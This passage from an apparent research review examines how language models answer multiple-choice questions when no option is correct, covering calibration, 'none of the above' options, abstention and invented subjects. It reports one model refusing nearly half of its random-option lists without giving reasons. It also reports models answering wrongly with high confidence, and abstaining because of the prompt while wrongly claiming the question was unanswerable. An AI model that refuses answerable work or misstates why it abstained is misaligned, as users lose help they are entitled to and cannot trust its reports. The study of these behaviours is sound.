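Each of these means is also the expected calibration error (ECE). The same models had an ECE of only 1 to 3 percentage points on ECtHR cases with exactly one violated article, but 83 to 87 points on the 153 cases that violated none of the listed articles. Checking calibration only on cases with a violation would not have revealed the larger error.

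Removing the two supporting passages from a HotpotQA question usually leaves eight, so the lowest possible top probability (1/K) is 0.125. Jev's mean top probability was 0.61, nearly five times that. This leaves 0.39 for the other seven passages combined, so the top passage's probability is roughly ten times their average, although none of the eight answers the question.

Replacing related options with unrelated ones mostly did not lower confidence much. On MetaTool, swapping related tools for random ones changed mean confidence by at most 3 points. On HotpotQA, the swap lowered Jev's confidence by 3 points, and only d1's fell sharply, from 0.67 to 0.49. Luna's confidence was higher on random passages than on related ones, but its figures exclude the many lists it refused to answer.

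Luna refused 14,420 of the 31,435 lists of random options, or 46%, without giving reasons. Those 31,435 lists include 9,975 that offered "none of the above", so the refusal rate on the rest could be anywhere from 21% to 67%. Munot resent one refused request seven times, changing one thing each time. Luna answered when Munot replaced the question with one that a listed passage fitted, added a fitting passage to the list, or added a "none of the above" option. In that case at least, Luna seems to have refused because no option was suitable.

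Luna's refusals therefore carry information that its option probabilities lack. They also distort the comparison with the other models, because Luna's mean of 0.71 on random HotpotQA passages covers only the lists it answered, probably those where some passage looked relevant. Luna refuses much less often when the wrong options are plausible. It refused 3,792 lists outside the random lists and a separate test with identical options. Even if all of these were related lists with no correct option and no option such as "none of the above", Luna would have refused only 29% of such lists.

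### Support tickets without the right queue

Whether a model becomes confident when forced to divide its probability among wrong options depends heavily on the model. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Typedbench*, where they gave six models the same items.

A program generates the benchmark's items, because models may have seen public datasets in training. Seven generators fill in templates for support tickets, phishing emails, server logs and similar material. Each template contains tagged facts, and a stated rule derives the answer key from them. This avoids labeling mistakes, which can invalidate a question meant to have no correct option. In one ticket, a customer who can still log in wants to change the email address on an account, so the correct queue is "account". The benchmark also includes versions of its items with a single change each, for comparison with the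 originals.

For the withheld-option test, Sharma and colleagues removed the true queue from the list for 54 of 200 tickets. Without "account", for instance, the ticket about the email address could only go to a wrong queue, such as billing, shipping or technical support. They tested Jev, three sizes of Kev (an open family of decision models built on Qwen3.5) and two versions of Laya (a smaller open model). The AUROC in the table compares tickets with and without their true queue.

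| Model | Mean confidence, true queue listed | Mean confidence, true queue withheld | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Kev-9B | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Kev-4B | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Kev-0.8B | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Laya, English version | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

Kev-9B and Jev were given the same tickets and the same wrong queues, and both models' probabilities must sum to 1, but Kev-9B's confidence fell by 48 points and Jev's by 10. The sum-to-1 requirement therefore does not push confidence anywhere near 0.89. Poor task performance does not explain Kev-9B's larger drop either, since both models almost always chose the right queue when it was listed.

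The difference affects how well a confidence threshold works. Jev's mean confidence was 0.89, so at most 12 of the 54 tickets can have had a confidence of 0.5 or less, and a threshold of 0.5 would still have let Jev send most of them to a wrong queue. With Kev-9B, a well-chosen threshold would catch nearly all of them and hold back few good tickets.

The reason the models differ is less clear. Kev divides its raw scores by a fixed number between 2.1 and 2.4 before converting them to probabilities. This makes the probabilities more even and may explain part of the low 0.43. It is unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.99, which depends only on how the tickets rank by confidence. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest Kev did better than the middle one. General overconfidence doesn't explain Jev's result either, because Jev's probabilities were too low on the benchmark's ordinary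 ticket and phishing questions.

The test has only 54 cases, and their tickets come from just 15 templates, so many of the cases are similar. Queues such as billing and shipping are also easy to tell apart, so a model that detects a missing queue may not detect a missing diagnosis among a dozen similar ones. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a model can avoid high confidence when no option is correct.

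### Medical questions and diagnoses

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model gave an answer and stated its confidence.

In one setting, the researchers left the question and options intact but added a warning. The mildest version was that some clinical details may be incomplete, and the strongest was that the information may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. The warnings had little effect. Under the strongest one, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.6% and its mean stated confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%. GPT-4o-mini's confidence dropped the most, from 90.1% to 86.0%.

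The warnings removed no facts and left the correct option in place. Accuracy stayed about the same, so confidence should have too. This makes it hard to accept, as a point about calibration, Tahermazandarani and colleagues' view that the result shows a failure to respond to uncertainty. The problem in this setting is overconfidence that was present without any warning, especially in Mistral-7B, which stated an average confidence of 98.7% but got 49.8% of answers right.

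The other setting is closer to Munot's. The researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that option as right, so a model could still answer correctly in this setting.

| Model | Stated confidence, original question | Stated confidence, right option deleted | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
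|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 37% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 24% | 76% |

GPT-5 chose the opt-out option half as often as GPT-4o but made far fewer confident errors. Its stated confidence was above 0.8 on about a quarter of its wrong answers, compared with more than two thirds for GPT-4o. GPT-5 would therefore look worse if only choices were counted, but a user who checks stated confidence would be better protected with GPT-5. The two smallest models became slightly more confident when the correct option was removed.

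The replacement option, "insufficient information", is often false, because the question still contains all its clinical facts and only the correct option is missing. A model that works out the deleted diagnosis therefore has good reason to reject the replacement. Some of the errors in the table may come from this wording.

For four of the models, the researchers also recorded the option probability of the chosen answer. It averaged 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.66 for Mistral-7B. For LLaMA-3-8B it averaged only 0.28, just above the minimum of 0.25 for four options, although the model's stated confidence was 0.97. There is no matching figure for the original questions, so LLaMA's option probabilities may have been just as even before the correct option was deleted. Still, judging LLaMA's confidence by option probability alone would lead to the opposite conclusion from judging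 it by stated confidence alone.

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, looked at what would happen if a clinic accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and sent the rest to a specialist. They used 70 case descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. In 18 of the cases, the reference diagnosis was not among the candidates, so any choice was wrong. For six of the nine model setups, at least one of these wrong answers met the threshold and would have been accepted.

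Laya accounted for seven of the 12 accepted answers, and its accuracy on the other cases was no better than chance. Jev, GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft-Decision-1, GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning and Qwen3-8B accounted for one each. Without Laya, the threshold accepted 5 of 144 forced answers (3.5%). On the 52 cases that listed the reference diagnosis, it accepted 25% of Jev's answers and 44% of those from GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning.

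The models were therefore much less confident when the reference diagnosis was missing, but its absence may not have been the cause. The candidates were diagnoses that AI systems had proposed in an earlier study, so a missing reference diagnosis probably means that none of those systems proposed it, which suggests a difficult case. The models might have had low confidence on these 18 cases even if the list had included the reference diagnosis. Deleting it from the other 52 cases would have been a cleaner test.

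The sample is also too small to give a clinic much assurance. One accepted answer in 18 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to 27%. When few answers are accepted, a single such case also noticeably lowers the share that is correct. For Jev, that share fell from 11 of 13 (85%) to 11 of 14 (79%).

### Chat and reasoning models

Most studies of general-purpose models record what the model chooses when the correct option is removed, but few record its confidence. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, used very easy questions. In one, they gave the model 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4 and told it to respond solely with A or B. They counted how often a model objected or gave the true sum anyway.

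GPT-4o got every question right when one of the two options was correct, but never rejected both options when both were wrong. Llama 3.1-405B rejected both 42.5% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 64.5%. The math model Qwen2-Math-7B rejected both in 99% of cases before chat training and in 16% after it. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the rate fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, but a version trained further on human preferences rejected both every time.

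Some models chose a wrong option because the prompt demanded A or B, so the choice does not show that they computed 0 + 0 as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both options 0.1% of the time without a warning that the answer might not be listed, and 99% of the time with one. Warnings did not reliably lower option probabilities, though. After a warning, GPT-4o became more confident in its answer and GPT-4o-mini became less confident.

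All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer ones on multiple-choice questions about videos. When the correct option was removed and the models had no hint that this could happen, they pointed out the problem in 0% to 2.4% of cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.4% and GPT-4o at 1.0%. Asking the open model Qwen3-VL to reason step by step about each option raised its rate from 0.7% to 4.4%.

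Wang, Lin and colleagues also measured the confidence of six models in a version of the test that added "none of the above" as an option. The models' confidence distributions before and after removing the correct option largely overlapped. Two Gemma models gave most answers with confidence close to 1 in both conditions. Jev behaved similarly on the support tickets, although it is a different type of model and the task was of a different kind.

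Newer reasoning models do much better on mathematics when the prompt permits them to abstain. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and told the models to reply ABSTAIN if no listed option was valid. To rule out errors on problems a model couldn't solve, they also looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly in every run of the original test. On those questions, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Gemini 3.0 Flash 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

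The rates were higher outside mathematics. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. This is likely because a model can calculate a number and find that it isn't among the options, whereas the best remaining answer to a history or law question may look defensible. Kim and Jung caution that the two question sets also differ in size and in the number of options.

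Variations on the prompt give an indirect hint about confidence. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned nothing, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above one in five. Raising the penalty to 2 moves that threshold to one in three. If the models had chosen wrong options that they considered unlikely to be right, the higher penalty should have made them do so less often. Across the six models tested, changing the penalty moved the rate of wrong choices by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Either the models gave these wrong options a fairly high probability or they took little account of the penalty. Stating that there might be no valid option had far more effect. Compared with a prompt that mentioned only the penalty, it cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 31.2% to 9.1%.

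### Do models choose the least incorrect option?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, propose that results like these occur because a model picks the option that fits best without treating the others as false. On this account, the model gives the same answer as real knowledge would when the correct option is listed, and picks the next best option when it is removed.

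One study used MMLU and MedMCQA questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. The study then turned each option into a claim and asked the model whether it was true. GPT-4o rejected only 70% to 80% of the wrong claims, and LLaMA 3 70B only 37% to 44%. This is good evidence that choosing one option does not involve ruling out the rest.

In the first of four further tests, the four open models' confidence in the wrong claims they accepted was 84% to 99% of their confidence in the right claims they accepted. This comparison leaves out the wrong claims they rejected, so it understates the difference in their confidence between right and wrong claims.

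A more direct test replaced the right option with meaningless tokens and allowed the reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply about 60% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 33%, so both often chose a wrong option instead.

The researchers also asked the models to select all the correct options on questions they had previously got wrong. The selections included the right option in 79% to 94% of cases. That fits the account, but a model that selects nearly everything would do equally well. When the researchers replaced the wrong option a model had chosen with meaningless tokens, the model switched to the right answer in 31% to 58% of cases. Guessing among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time, so the lower results don't support the account.

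The newer experiments support one part of the account, the prediction that close substitutes for the correct answer are harder to reject. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' video questions, wrong options about the timing and order of events were more similar in wording to the deleted answer than other wrong options were, and most of the open models rejected them less often. These models were often more accurate than usual on the questions about perceiving time, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the lower rejection rate there.

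Under this account, a bad option can also get a high probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If seven of eight options have equal scores and the other scores 2.4 higher, that option gets a probability of 0.61, which is Jev's average on the related HotpotQA lists. Madrid-García and colleagues give the same explanation for the forced diagnoses that passed their threshold.

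But the "least incorrect" account does not predict how large the top option's lead will be. On the support tickets, Jev and Kev-9B chose among the same wrong queues, and one was usually confident while the other was not. Both models may have chosen the least incorrect queue, but that cannot explain the difference in their confidence, which must come from how each model turns an option's fit into a score.

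A model's choice sometimes doesn't depend on how well the option fits the question. Góral and colleagues replaced the numerical options in their arithmetic questions with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku always picked one of the nouns, while Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused. "Chair" doesn't seem a less incorrect sum than "apple", so the models that picked a noun were more likely just following the instruction.

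An option's position can also produce high confidence. Munot gave the decision models lists of five copies of a correct option, identical except for their random labels and positions. Equal treatment would give each copy a probability of 0.2. On MetaTool, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 77 percentage points for d1, 79 for Luna and 18 for Jev, and d1 and Luna chose the first copy in 98% of their answers. These copies were correct, so the result may not hold exactly for lists of wrong options. Still, when d1 or Luna is confident in a wrong option, it may be only because that option came first.

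## Offering "none of the above" or "I don't know"

Adding "none of the above" to a question with no correct option gives it a correct answer. The probabilities still sum to 1, but a model can now put nearly all of the probability on that answer, so the minimum calibration error of 1/K no longer applies.

How much the new option helps depends on the score the model gives it. In the nitrogen question without "lightning", cellular respiration had a probability of 0.67. The table adds "none of the above" with two different invented scores.

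| Option | Score | Probability without the added option | Added option scores 1 | Added option scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular respiration | 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Air pollution | 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Condensation | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| None of the above | 1 or 4 | – | 0.20 | 0.83 |

If the added option scores 1, the model still chooses cellular respiration, but if it scores 4, the model answers correctly. The added option can therefore signal that none of the others fits well, but only if its score rises when the others fit badly.

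A model's probability for "none of the above" is calibrated if it matches how often the other options are all wrong on similar questions. If one support ticket in ten belongs to no listed queue and a model can't tell which ones, it is calibrated if it gives "none of the above" a probability of 0.1 on every ticket. Testing this requires some questions that list a right answer and some that don't. In several of the tests below, "none of the above" is always right, so a model could get a perfect score by giving it a probability of 1 on every question without looking at the other options.

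### "None is right" and "I cannot tell"

"None of the above" is a claim about the options, so an answer key can mark it right or wrong. "I don't know" is about what the model can work out, which an answer key doesn't cover, so the probability the model gives this option can't be compared with how often it is correct. Whether "I don't know" is a good choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

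Suppose a question asks for 17 × 23 and offers 381, 401 and 411. Anyone who works out that the product is 391 should choose "none of the above" with near certainty, and "I don't know" would be false. If a question instead lists four possible years for an obscure treaty, someone who has never heard of the treaty has no good reason to choose one or to reject all four, so "I don't know" is the right reply.

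Many experiments offer a single option to cover both a missing correct answer and missing knowledge, as "insufficient information" did in the medical test in the previous section. A model that avoids such an option may not have detected that the correct answer is missing, or may have detected it but treated the option's wording as false.

### Early results with "none of the above"

The 2022 study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, tested language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. This held even for LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for the models.

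The researchers then replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU this was option D, whether or not D had been correct, so the new option was the right answer to only some questions. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for option D became much less accurate. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and putting 5 or 20 solved examples in the prompt did not fix this.

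The same models did well when asked whether a single proposed answer was true. The largest was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The difference may arise partly because choosing "none of the above" requires several correct judgments at once. If a model rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, independently, it rejects all three only 73% of the time.

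Wang and colleagues, who proposed the "least incorrect option" account, extended the test to more models. They took questions that a model could reliably answer and replaced the right option with "none of the above". Some prompts included examples in which that option was correct. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were able to choose it, but the other models consistently failed to.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of this kind, evaluated 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions: the original, one with "none of the above" in place of the right answer, and one with it in place of a wrong answer. Accuracy was 30% to 50% lower when "none of the above" was right. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the option replaced a wrong answer, the models scored roughly as they had on the originals, so the mere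 presence of the phrase does not explain the drop.

Students have the same difficulty, though perhaps for different reasons. Tam and colleagues cite a classroom study in which average scores fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when "none of the above" was the right answer.

The models did better in mathematics, as they did with the deleted options in the previous section. Performance fell by 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics.

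Some of the options left after the correct answer was deleted may have been acceptable. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude unsuitable questions, such as one where deleting "a fetus" would leave "an embryo", the previous stage of development. They used GPT-4o for most of this sorting. On a sample of 200 questions, its classifications matched those of human reviewers 72.4% of the time, so the data probably still contain doubtful cases. These would make the drop look larger than it is, especially outside mathematics.

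Offering "none of the above" made calibration possible, but GPT-4o-mini's confidence was on average only 0.03 lower when that option was the right answer. Its accuracy on those questions was 47.6%. If its accuracy fell by 30% to 50%, as the other models' did, it lost at least 20 percentage points, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy widened by at least 17 points.

How Tam and colleagues measured confidence may explain part of this. The models reasoned step by step before answering, which tends to raise the final letter's probability even when the reasoning leads to a wrong option. College mathematics was one of three subjects in which average confidence rose slightly, by 0.01. Confidence there rose by 0.048 on correct answers and did not change on incorrect ones.

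The wording of the option also affected accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 47.6% of the time with "none of the above" but 37.6% with "answer not found". For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 32.3% and 13.4%. Anyone who adds such an option should therefore test the wording with the model that will use it.

### How often decision models choose the option

Decision models can be very good at choosing "none of the above" when the other options are clearly irrelevant. Munot added it to lists without a correct option, so it was always the right answer. The table shows how often each model chose it.

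| Wrong options offered | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, related passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| ECtHR, articles of the Convention | 37% | 7% | 17% |

Luna's rates again leave out the lists it refused.

A model's confidence in a forced choice is a poor guide to whether offering "none of the above" will help. On random tools, Jev's mean confidence was 0.78 without that option, yet it chose the option 95% of the time when Munot offered it. The model could evidently detect that the tools were unsuitable, although its forced-choice probabilities gave little sign of this. On the human-rights cases, its confidence without the option was only slightly higher, at 0.83, but it chose "none of the above" in just 37% of them.

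The human-rights cases are probably harder because they began as complaints. The facts usually describe a grievance that one of the listed articles could cover, even if the court found no violation. To choose "none of the above", a model has to reach the court's conclusion rather than just notice that an article is off topic.

A model could also get high rates by choosing "none of the above" too often. Another of Munot's tests, which used lists of ten tools, one of them correct, followed by the option "None", puts an upper limit on this error. Jev chose the correct tool 78% to 80% of the time, depending on its position, d1 69% to 74% and Luna 67% to 80%. Jev therefore wrongly chose "None" on at most 22% of the lists and Luna on at most 33%. The true rates are probably lower, since the models must have chosen a wrong tool on some lists.

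Sharma and colleagues repeated their support-ticket test with the option added. On the 54 tickets whose true queue was missing, the models chose "none of the above" at these rates:

| Model | Chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|
| Laya, English version | 100% |
| Kev-9B | 98% |
| Kev-0.8B | 96% |
| Kev-4B | 93% |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 76% |
| Jev | 56% |

Even with a "none of the above" option, Jev would still have sent about 24 of the 54 tickets to a wrong queue. Without that option, its confidence also separated the two kinds of ticket worst. However, a model can do poorly on one form of the test and well on the other. Laya's English version had the second-lowest AUROC (0.82) without the option, but chose "none of the above" every time it was offered. Since that answer was correct for all 54 tickets, this result can't show whether Laya also rejects queues that fit.

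Jev's 56% is surprisingly low compared with its 95% to 100% on Munot's random options. A support queue such as "technical" may seem close enough for a ticket about an email address, while a randomly drawn tool has nothing to do with the request. On both tests, the option to decline the listed answers works best when the wrong answers are least plausible, which is also when people would need it least.

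### Permission to reject the options

A prompt can also allow a model to reject every listed answer, even when "none of the above" is not among them. Góral and colleagues tried this in their test with two wrong answers to an easy sum. They warned the model in one version of the prompt that the answer might not be listed, gave no hint in another, and told it in a third to choose an option even if both were wrong.

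| Model | Rejected both, with warning | No hint | Told to choose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 28% | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| o1-mini | 39% | 41.8% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

The warning greatly changed some models' responses but had almost no effect on GPT-4o's. All versions of the prompt kept the instruction to reply only with A or B, so a model had to break that instruction to follow the warning. Adding an option such as "none of the above" removes this conflict. Llama's last figure is odd because the model rejected both answers far more often when told to choose one anyway than when given no hint. That instruction may have worked as a warning because it included the possibility that both options were wrong.

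Other changes to the prompt also had large effects. Llama's rejection rate averaged 80% across six ways of telling it to answer with a letter, compared with 42.5% for the original wording. Step-by-step reasoning also raised rejection rates considerably. A rate measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do under another. Góral and colleagues found that people, too, tend to follow the instruction and pick a wrong answer.

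Kim and Jung's mathematics test explicitly offered newer models the reply ABSTAIN. Deleting the marked answer can leave another correct option in the list. For example, one question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options include both 1:04, the marked answer, and 15:60, which is also correct. Kim and Jung excluded 119 such doubtful questions out of 1,237.

As the previous section reported, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. Without the exclusions, the figures would have been 13.5% and 23.0%. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort and might do better at a higher setting.

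Two replies from GPT-5-mini show how this happens. For one question, it correctly calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.582. The correct option, 1.581, had been removed, so it chose 1.618 as the closest value. The other question asks how many vertices a graph needs to guarantee either a triangle or two unconnected vertices. GPT-5-mini found the answer, 3, and wrote that it wasn't listed. It then cited a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that 6 must be the intended answer.

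In both cases the model found that its answer was missing, then assumed that the list must contain the intended answer, although the prompt had told it to abstain if no choice was correct. That assumption would often be sensible for a real exam with a misprint. Because the errors come from this assumption, better mathematics alone won't remove them.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of reliably solved questions on which each model chose a wrong option. All three prompts stated the scoring rule and permitted ABSTAIN.

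| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain "if you are unsure" | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |

Telling the models to abstain when unsure gave slightly worse results for three of the six. This makes sense if ABSTAIN then means "I cannot tell", because a model that has just solved the problem has no reason to choose it. Telling the models to abstain if no choice is correct lowered the rate for all six, by 8 to 30 percentage points compared with the scoring rule alone.

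The size of the penalty for a wrong answer made almost no difference, but the penalties were mild. Even under the harshest, a model that gave its chosen option a 40% chance of being correct should have answered. A penalty of 20 points, which would make answering worthwhile only when that chance is above 83%, would be a much better test of whether models take the penalty into account.

Reasoning also affected the rate for some models. When Kim and Jung asked for an answer without any explanation, the rate rose from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rate hardly changed for GPT-5-mini, which can reason before it writes its reply.

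The study cannot show how often the models abstain when they shouldn't. It offered ABSTAIN only on questions from which the correct answer had been removed, so a program that always replied ABSTAIN would have scored perfectly.

### Abstaining when the right answer is listed

To measure both errors, a test must offer the same option to abstain whether or not a right answer is listed. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* with 194 questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had two versions, both of which included the option "I abstain from answering". One version also listed the right answer and three wrong ones, and the other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort.

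The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the study's overall scores. It shows how often a model was right when the correct answer was listed and the model chose to answer.

| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer replaced | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
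| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Astra abstained 74.1% of the time when the right answer was missing, but almost as often when it was present, so the 74.1% alone overstates how well it notices missing answers. Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Fable 5.1.

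The difficulty of the questions explains only part of the small change. A model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that it is missing, but Sol got 58% right when the answer was listed. If it either knew the answer or guessed among the four options, it knew about 43% of the answers, yet its abstention rose by just 1.9 points when they were removed. The wording may also have contributed, since "I abstain from answering" does not mention that the options may all be wrong. Kim and Jung's results suggest that a clearer instruction would have helped.

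Astra abstained often, but when it answered, it was right far more often than the other models. It seems to have abstained mainly where it was likely to be wrong, which could be very useful to a researcher who can look up the remaining answers. Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half of the questions but was right no more often on the rest than the Gemini models, which rarely abstained. Sonnet 5 either chose poorly when to abstain or knew fewer of the answers.

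Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them. If some of the supposedly wrong options are defensible, some of the apparent failures to abstain are errors in the answer key.

Offering the option can also cause models to abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to logic questions whose right answer was always "True" or "False". DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The option's position made little difference.

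When the researchers replaced the answer option "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose the random word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option, not genuine uncertainty, triggers this abstention. Their main evidence is that the models got about 66% of the questions they had abstained on right once "Unknown" was removed. But guessing between "True" and "False" would get 50% right, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew only about a third of the answers. Without the option, the models got 79% of all the questions right, so they tended to abstain on the harder ones. They also abstained more often when a problem needed more steps of reasoning. The results show convincingly that offering the option produces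 abstention, but the abstention still depends on uncertainty to some degree.

The value of offering "Unknown" depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Without the option, the models were right on 79% of the questions and wrong on 21%. With it, they were right on about 60%, wrong on 6% and abstained on the rest. The option therefore removed 15 percentage points of wrong answers, but also 20 points of right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true for a medical service but not for a quiz program.

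The models also gave the wrong reason for abstaining. When Ling and colleagues asked them whether they had abstained because they were unable to answer or because the question was unanswerable, the models chose the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question had an answer. In a logic problem, "unknown" can mean that the premises don't settle the matter, but it would still be a mistake to read these abstentions as evidence that the question has no answer.

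The effect almost vanished on ordinary four-option questions, where "Unknown" was a fifth option. The models chose it at most 7.4% of the time, even on hard questions. On LogiQA, GPT-5.4-nano was right only about half the time but chose "Unknown" on just 5.6% of the questions. On one true/false set, the same model chose "Unknown" 69% of the time, although it had been right on 62% of the questions without that option. The abstention rate therefore depends heavily on the form of the question and is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

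Training a model to choose "none of the above" when it is right can also make the model choose it when it is wrong. Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU questions with this option, using pairs of right and wrong replies. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Accuracy on questions without the option stayed about the same. The training therefore raises overall accuracy only if "none of the above" is right for more than about 24% of the questions that offer it. At a help desk where 5% of tickets have no suitable queue, it would lower overall accuracy.

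A confidence threshold, like the one Plaut and colleagues tested, leaves the question unchanged. The operator can set the balance between errors and abstentions by moving the threshold, whereas with an added option, that balance depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. But a threshold fails when a model stays confident even though no option is correct. Of the 54 tickets from Sharma and colleagues that Jev could only send to a wrong queue, a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped at most 12, while "none of the above" stopped about 30.

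## Questions about invented subjects

A researcher can ask about something that doesn't exist to be sure that a model can't know the answer. One way is to put a made-up name into an ordinary question. *Understanding Fabrication*, from the German infection research center Helmholtz HZI, uses the same questions for 200 made-up bacterial strains. Some of the names, such as Crimson Horizon, clearly break the rules of bacterial naming, while others, such as *Luminaricella splendens*, follow all of them. Comparing the answers for the two kinds of names can show whether models fabricate more when a name looks real.

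Researchers can also write a text about the invented subject, base questions on it, and give the model only the questions. "Accuracy" is then the rate at which the model's answers match the answer key, which is about 25% with four options and a random key. A much higher rate can't come from knowledge of the subject, because the subject is invented. Either the questions and their options reveal the keyed answers, or the model guesses the same way as whoever wrote them.

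### The Glianorex

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex, which regulates emotions through hormones. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option exam questions based on it, 488 in all. The models also translated the questions into French.

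Fourteen language models answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and got 63.8% right on average. GPT-4o did best, with 69% to 74% depending on the language and on which model had written the questions. Two physicians, who also hadn't seen the textbooks, each got 27 of 100 English questions right, about what guessing would give.

One published example shows how a model can do so well. It describes a man who works night shifts, exercises little, eats food low in micronutrients and often drinks alcohol. The answer marked correct recommends a strategy for his body clock, an exercise plan, a supplement and giving up alcohol. A reader can match these recommendations to the description without knowing anything about the organ.

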